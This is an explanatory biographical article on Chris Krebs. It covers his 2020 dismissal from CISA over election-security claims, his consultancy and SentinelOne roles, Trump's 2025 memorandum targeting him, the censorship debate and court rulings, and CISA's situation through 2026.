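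Starr was right that a judge who dismisses a case on those grounds has not ruled out fraud, but some judges did consider the evidence. Jesse Binnall, the Trump campaign's lawyer in Nevada, told the senators that his experts had found 130,000 instances of fraud and that nobody had refuted them. The trial judge there had already reviewed the evidence and ruled that the campaign had not proved its claims under any standard of proof. The experts had mostly compared voter lists with other records, which produces false matches when records are out of date. A driving licence file, for example, may still list someone as a noncitizen years after they become a citizen.

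The complaint about late voting was mainly a dispute over who could change election rules. Pennsylvania's highest court had extended the deadline for postal ballots, and officials set aside the roughly 10,000 that arrived after election day. Biden won the state by about 80,000 votes without counting those ballots.

Ron Johnson, who chaired the hearing, had no doubt that some fraud had occurred, but he acknowledged that the courts, the states and the Electoral College had collectively concluded that it would not have changed the outcome. Trump was wrong about the voting machines in the reason he gave for the dismissal, and neither he nor his lawyers had shown fraud on the scale he alleged.

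### How secure is "most secure"?

The claim that the election was "the most secure in American history" is the weakest part of the joint statement. No agreed measure exists for ranking elections by security, and the signatories did not offer one. They published the statement nine days after the vote, when, by their own account, officials were still "reviewing and double checking the entire election process". The three signatories from voting equipment companies were also partly vouching for their own products.

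Krebs defended the claim by citing changes since 2016, including the spread of paper records and the sharing of warnings between election offices. All 50 states also had sensors that checked their networks for known signs of hacking. These measures are good evidence that the 2020 election was more secure than the 2016 one. They do little to show that it was more secure than elections held before computers, which had other weaknesses but no software to hack.

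Paper ballots protect a result only if someone checks them, as Johnson told Krebs. The 59 experts wanted every state to adopt risk-limiting audits, in which officials examine a random sample of paper ballots and keep adding to it until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won.

Conservative critics also questioned the experts' consistency. More than half of the experts had signed a 2017 letter urging Congress to improve election security, according to The Federalist's *Experts claiming no evidence of 2020 fraud sounded the alarm* (2020). The experts had addressed this in their own letter, saying that they had warned about flaws for years but that a flaw does not show that anyone has exploited it. They also claimed less than the councils, which had called the election the most secure in history. The experts said only that they knew of no credible evidence that technical compromise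 had altered the outcome in any state. Krebs would have been easier to defend if CISA had published only this narrower claim.

### After the dismissal

After Trump dismissed him, Krebs wrote on Twitter, "Honored to serve. We did it right." Ben Sasse, a Republican senator, said Krebs "obviously should not be fired". Matthew Travis, Krebs's deputy, left too, and Brandon Wales, the agency's executive director, became acting director.

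On 30 November Joseph diGenova, a lawyer for the Trump campaign, said on air that Krebs should be "drawn and quartered" and "taken out at dawn and shot". Krebs responded the next day in a Washington Post article, repeating that nobody had rigged the election and saying that threats would not stop him from telling the truth. On 8 December he sued diGenova, the campaign and the broadcaster Newsmax TV for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress and civil conspiracy. He said diGenova's remarks had brought "a barrage of threats and harassment".

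Eight days later he testified before the committee that had approved his nomination in 2018. He urged Congress to eliminate the remaining paperless voting machines and to give election offices dependable yearly funding. He also asked his fellow Republicans to condemn the threats against election workers. According to The Washington Times (2020), Trump wrote that Krebs had been "totally excoriated and proven wrong". Johnson had pressed Krebs hard on whether the Trump campaign had received enough access to ballots and machines, but had also given Krebs and CISA much of the credit for the spread of paper ballots.

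DiGenova apologised to Krebs in April 2021.

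## Consulting, SentinelOne and the April 2025 directive, 2021 to 2026

### Krebs Stamos Group and SolarWinds

By the time diGenova apologised, Krebs had founded a consultancy, Krebs Stamos Group, with Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The Record's *SentinelOne to acquire cybersecurity consulting firm Krebs Stamos Group* dates the firm to 2021, while some accounts give 2020. The dates can differ by only a few weeks, because Krebs left CISA in mid-November 2020 and the firm had a client by early January. It advised large companies on cybersecurity, particularly foreign threats and how to respond to a crisis.

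Its first client, SolarWinds, was dealing with a hack. The Texas company makes Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks. Hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into the system where SolarWinds assembled its software and hidden a back door in Orion's updates. Customers began installing the updates in March 2020. These carried the company's genuine digital signature, so customers' computers accepted them as legitimate. Up to 18,000 organisations installed a tainted version. From these, the hackers chose about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including DHS, and broke further into their systems.

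Most of this happened while Krebs led CISA. The agency's intrusion detection system for federal networks mainly compared traffic with signs of known attacks, and this attack was new. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, uncovered it in December 2020 after its staff asked why an employee's account had registered a second phone. The intruders had gone undetected for about nine months, and Krebs had told the Senate in 2018 to judge his organisation partly by how quickly it found intruders.

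In a television interview that December, Krebs accepted that the intrusion had happened on his watch. CISA had missed it, as had the National Security Agency and most of the security industry. But protecting civilian federal networks was the part of CISA's job where it had the most authority.

SolarWinds hired Krebs less than two months after he left government, to help it recover from an intrusion his agency had missed. Federal law stops most senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but generally lets them advise a company behind the scenes. There is no public evidence that Krebs broke these rules. His knowledge of how the government responds to a breach was useful to SolarWinds, but the company was probably also paying for his reputation, which was then very high among its customers.

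### The sale to SentinelOne

SentinelOne, which sells software that detects attacks on computers and cloud systems, bought Krebs Stamos Group on 8 November 2023. SentinelOne (2023) announced the purchase the next day without disclosing the terms. SentinelOne's *Form 10 Q Q3 FY24*, its next quarterly report to investors, gives the price as about $14.0 million in cash for the whole firm, subject to the usual adjustments. This was a small purchase for a company with revenue of $164.2 million in the previous quarter. It had paid $534.8 million for another security company, Attivo Networks, in 2022. The filing gives only the total price, so Krebs's share is not public.

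According to CRN's *Krebs Leaves SentinelOne Amid Trump Administration Fight*, Krebs had already sat on the advisory board of the buyer, SentinelOne, since June 2021, the month the company went public. This tied him to a security supplier for more than two years while his own firm advised other companies on security.

SentinelOne built a new advisory unit, PinnacleOne, around the two founders. Krebs became its president and SentinelOne's chief intelligence and public policy officer, and Stamos became chief trust officer. The unit offered to tell executives who was targeting them and why, how strong their defences were, and how to deal with changing regulations. SentinelOne described it as "a think tank for hire". Stamos promised "independent advisory services", although PinnacleOne belonged to a company that sold security software.

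Krebs also co-chaired the Aspen Institute's US cybersecurity group, had a role at the University of Virginia, where he had studied, and was a paid commentator on CBS News. In 2024 he returned to government part-time as a member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents. DHS disbanded the board in January 2025. SecurityWeek reported that it was investigating Salt Typhoon at the time, a group linked to the Chinese government that had hacked several US phone companies.

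### What Trump ordered

On 9 April 2025, less than three months into his second term, Trump signed a directive about Krebs. SentinelOne and many news reports called it an executive order, but the Office of the Federal Register officially lists it as the *Memorandum on Addressing Risks From Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025). The distinction made little difference to Krebs, because federal agencies must carry out a lawful presidential instruction in either form.

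The White House directive, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, calls Krebs "a significant bad-faith actor who weaponized and abused his Government authority". Most of its accusations concern censorship. Trump alleged that CISA under Krebs had suppressed conservative views while claiming to fight disinformation, and had "recruited and coerced" the big social media platforms to help. He accused the agency of secretly working to hide the controversy over Hunter Biden's laptop from the public, and of promoting censorship of information about the election, including the known risks of some voting methods. He also accused Krebs of trying to discredit widely held views on COVID-19 that differed from CISA's.

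The remaining accusation was that Krebs had "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". Trump had dismissed Krebs over this dispute in 2020, and the evidence for Krebs's position had only grown stronger since then. Trump cited no evidence in the directive for any of the charges.

He gave four main orders:

- Agencies were to revoke any active security clearance Krebs held. Krebs did not answer when Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* asked whether he still had one.
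- They were to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs", including SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those people should keep them.
- The attorney general and the homeland security secretary were to review Krebs's conduct as a government employee. They were to look for breaches of federal employment standards, leaks of classified information, and conduct contrary to an order against censorship that Trump had signed on his first day back in office.
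- As part of that review, they were to examine everything CISA had done over the previous six years, then send the president a joint report with recommendations.

Krebs led CISA for only about 19 of those 72 months. The directive set no deadline for the report and did not accuse him of a specific crime. SentinelOne said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* that it would cooperate, that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances, and that it did not expect a material effect on its business.

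### The case that CISA censored speech

The censorship charge is better supported than the claim of a stolen election. In 2018 and 2020, when state or local election officials reported social media posts they considered false, CISA staff forwarded the reports to the platforms, which decided whether to act. Staff called this "switchboarding". Many of the posts were by ordinary Americans, so a government agency was passing on complaints about speech that the First Amendment mostly protects, even when it is wrong.

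Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee set out this case in two staff reports in 2023. The June report focused on CISA, but much of what it described, such as the work of an advisory panel on misinformation, happened after Krebs left. The November report, which is more relevant to him, covered the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who tracked false claims about the 2020 vote and reported some of them to platforms. Stamos, then at Stanford University, was one of the partnership's leaders. The committee published a July 2020 email in which a member of the partnership wrote that they had set it up "at the request of DHS/CISA".

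The Stanford researchers denied that CISA had asked for the project, and said the idea came from students who had interned there. Even by their account, the partnership had close ties to CISA, which had helped connect it with a CISA-funded non-profit that collected reports from election officials. The partnership later calculated that platforms had acted on 35% of the links it reported, removing 13% and mostly labelling the rest. Critics could also reasonably point out that Krebs and Stamos went into business together within weeks of the election.

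The Federalist's *Trump’s Next Target In Dismantling The Censorship Complex Is CISA* (2025) welcomed the directive and urged Congress to put such policies into law, so that a later president could not restore what it called a "speech policing apparatus". The Federalist has an interest in the matter because it says it was among the targets of a State Department office that Trump's administration had just closed.

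### Replies and court rulings

Krebs's defenders can point out that CISA could not fine the platforms or order them to delete anything, and that it commonly told them by email that responding was voluntary. The platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the links the partnership reported, which is hard to reconcile with coercion. Krebs also worked for Trump until two weeks after the election, so the White House could have stopped the practice at any time before the vote.

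Some of the narrower accusations are even weaker. CISA published its own assessment of the risks of postal voting in July 2020, so it was not hiding them. On COVID-19, it gave local officials material to answer rumours such as the claim that 5G phone masts spread the virus, which had led people in several countries to set masts on fire. People may object to such advocacy by a government agency, but it did not stop anyone from speaking. On the laptop, CISA took part in meetings where officials warned platforms that foreign hackers might leak stolen documents before the election. Most of the evidence about those warnings concerns the FBI, and a general warning is very different from asking a platform to suppress a particular story.

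The main court case began in 2022, when Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued federal agencies. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred CISA and others from pressing platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court removed CISA from the injunction that September but added it back in October, the best ruling the critics obtained against the agency. The court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment by strongly encouraging platforms' decisions, in part through its work alongside the FBI.

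In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue. They had to link a restriction on their own posts to a particular agency's actions, but the platforms had often restricted posts for their own reasons. The majority also thought that many of the trial judge's factual findings were wrong. The Court did not decide whether CISA had broken the law, so the ruling neither cleared Krebs nor supported Trump's statement that such conduct "violates the First Amendment".

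The evidence best supports the more modest criticism that CISA, as a security agency that needs the trust of both parties, should not have been forwarding complaints about citizens' political posts to platforms, even with a note saying that the platforms could ignore them. CISA had stopped this practice, known as switchboarding, by the 2022 midterms. Trump's charge of coercion requires proof of a threat, and neither the House reports nor the lawsuit showed that CISA made one during Krebs's time there.

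### Resignation and investigation

Krebs resigned from SentinelOne on 16 April 2025, a week after the directive. IT Brew's *After being targeted by Trump administration* (2025) quotes his email to colleagues. In it, he wrote that he had contacted Tomer Weingarten, the chief executive, as soon as the news broke, told him "This is my fight, not the company's," and offered to leave. He added that the fight would need his full attention, and compared his situation to that of the law firms Trump had recently targeted. Weingarten thanked him for his "transparency and integrity", according to CyberScoop.

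The explanation is believable, though it leaves open how much the company wanted him to stay. SentinelOne had federal contracts and had called the White House "a crucial collaborator" in its first statement. It had little to gain from a long public fight with the president over something an executive had done in an earlier job.

At the end of April Krebs lost his membership of Global Entry, a programme that lets approved travellers pass through US border control faster. He suspected retribution. US Customs and Border Protection, the part of DHS that runs the programme, can exclude anyone under investigation by law enforcement under its rules. The loss may therefore have followed routinely from the investigation, but Trump had ordered that investigation.

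The security industry was slow to defend him. Computing's *Trump orders probe and revokes clearance of ex-CISA director Chris Krebs* described it as "cowed into silence". Many security companies sell to the government and employ people with clearances, so the order against SentinelOne's staff gave them an obvious reason to keep quiet. On 28 April, however, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an open letter in which individual security professionals asked the administration to reverse its actions. EFF argued that if the government could punish one of them for reporting honestly on a system's security, it could punish any of them.

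Votebeat (2025) reported that election officials feared they would face retribution too. In August, Democrats on the Senate committee that had once approved Krebs's nomination cited the investigation as an example of constitutional violations (Beard, 2025, *Senate Democrats issue report citing CISA workforce cuts, Krebs investigation*).

In *Regime Change*, a book on Trump's White House published in June 2026, the New York Times reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan describe how the directive came about. They write that someone reminded Trump that Krebs had denied there was fraud in 2020, and that Trump then told his staff to "take a look at" him. If this is right, the election dispute came first and the censorship charges were added to it. The directive would then look much more like a personal reprisal, though the charges could still be true.

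In spring 2025 a DHS spokesperson said that law enforcement agencies were actively investigating Krebs, but declined to explain why. Mediaite's *DOJ’s Shocking Investigation Into Chris Krebs For Stating Trump Lost 2020 Election* attributed confirmation of the investigation to the Justice Department instead. No charge, finished report or decision to drop the case appears to have been publicly announced since then.

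### CISA in 2026

CISA, Krebs's former agency, lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. The administration began the layoffs with staff who worked on election security and disinformation, and kept the results of its review of that work private, according to CyberScoop's *CISA completed its election security review. It won’t make the results public*. By June 2026 the agency was preparing to hire hundreds of people, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*.

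CISA has had no confirmed director in Trump's second term. Trump first nominated Sean Plankey, but a Republican senator placed a hold on him and the nomination stalled. Nick Andersen became acting director in February 2026 and won praise, but by November he was nearing the legal limit on his time in the post, according to Starks (2026) in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*. Trump then chose Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir. At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio avoided questions about CISA's budget and staffing, as Geller (2026) reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. Joe Biden won the 2020 popular vote by about seven million votes, but LoSapio also refused to say who had won it, according to KOAA's *Trump nominee to lead election security agency* (2026).

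### The Krebs Group

Krebs now runs The Krebs Group, which advises clients on cyber risk and AI. A private consultancy does not have to name its clients, so viewers who see him comment on the news cannot easily tell whether any of his clients have a stake in the story.

He still comments often. On 20 November 2026 he discussed a run of technology outages with William Brangham in PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026). Officials had repeatedly said that the outages were not attacks, but concern was growing that AI would soon make serious attacks more likely. The White House had just removed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and picked the Pentagon's chief information officer to replace him, according to DiMolfetta's *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (2026).

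PBS invited him back on 3 December to talk to Amna Nawaz about encryption, the mathematics that keeps data such as bank transfers and private messages secret. Earlier that day the National Security Agency had warned that AI might be close to making current cybersecurity standards obsolete. Hours later several large technology firms jointly urged companies to move to new encryption standards, as PBS News' *Tech companies issue warning on AI threats to encryption and cybersecurity* (2026) explains. Such a move takes years because each organisation has to find everywhere it uses the old methods and then replace or update the software and equipment.
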